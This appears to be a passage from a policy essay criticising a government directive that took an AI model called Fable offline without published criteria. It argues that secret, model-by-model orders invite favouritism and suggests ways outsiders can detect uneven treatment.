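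The June directive is the best recent example of the government exercising discretion without published criteria. British and American officials had both reviewed Fable before its launch, and the government then forced it offline within a day of a company's complaint, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Commerce never published the letter, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warned that one-off private orders leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. The Cato Institute expects such orders to keep laboratories worried about further government action.

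The testing framework that followed has the same weakness. Conner also asks who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Even when officials keep their reasons secret, outsiders can look for this problem by checking whether models with similar scores receive different treatment, whether orders cite a test result, and whether restrictions end without explanation after private talks. Favouritism would be especially damaging in a ban meant to prevent coups, because a government that can secretly decide, model by model, who may publish could keep capable AI from its opponents while its allies use it freely.
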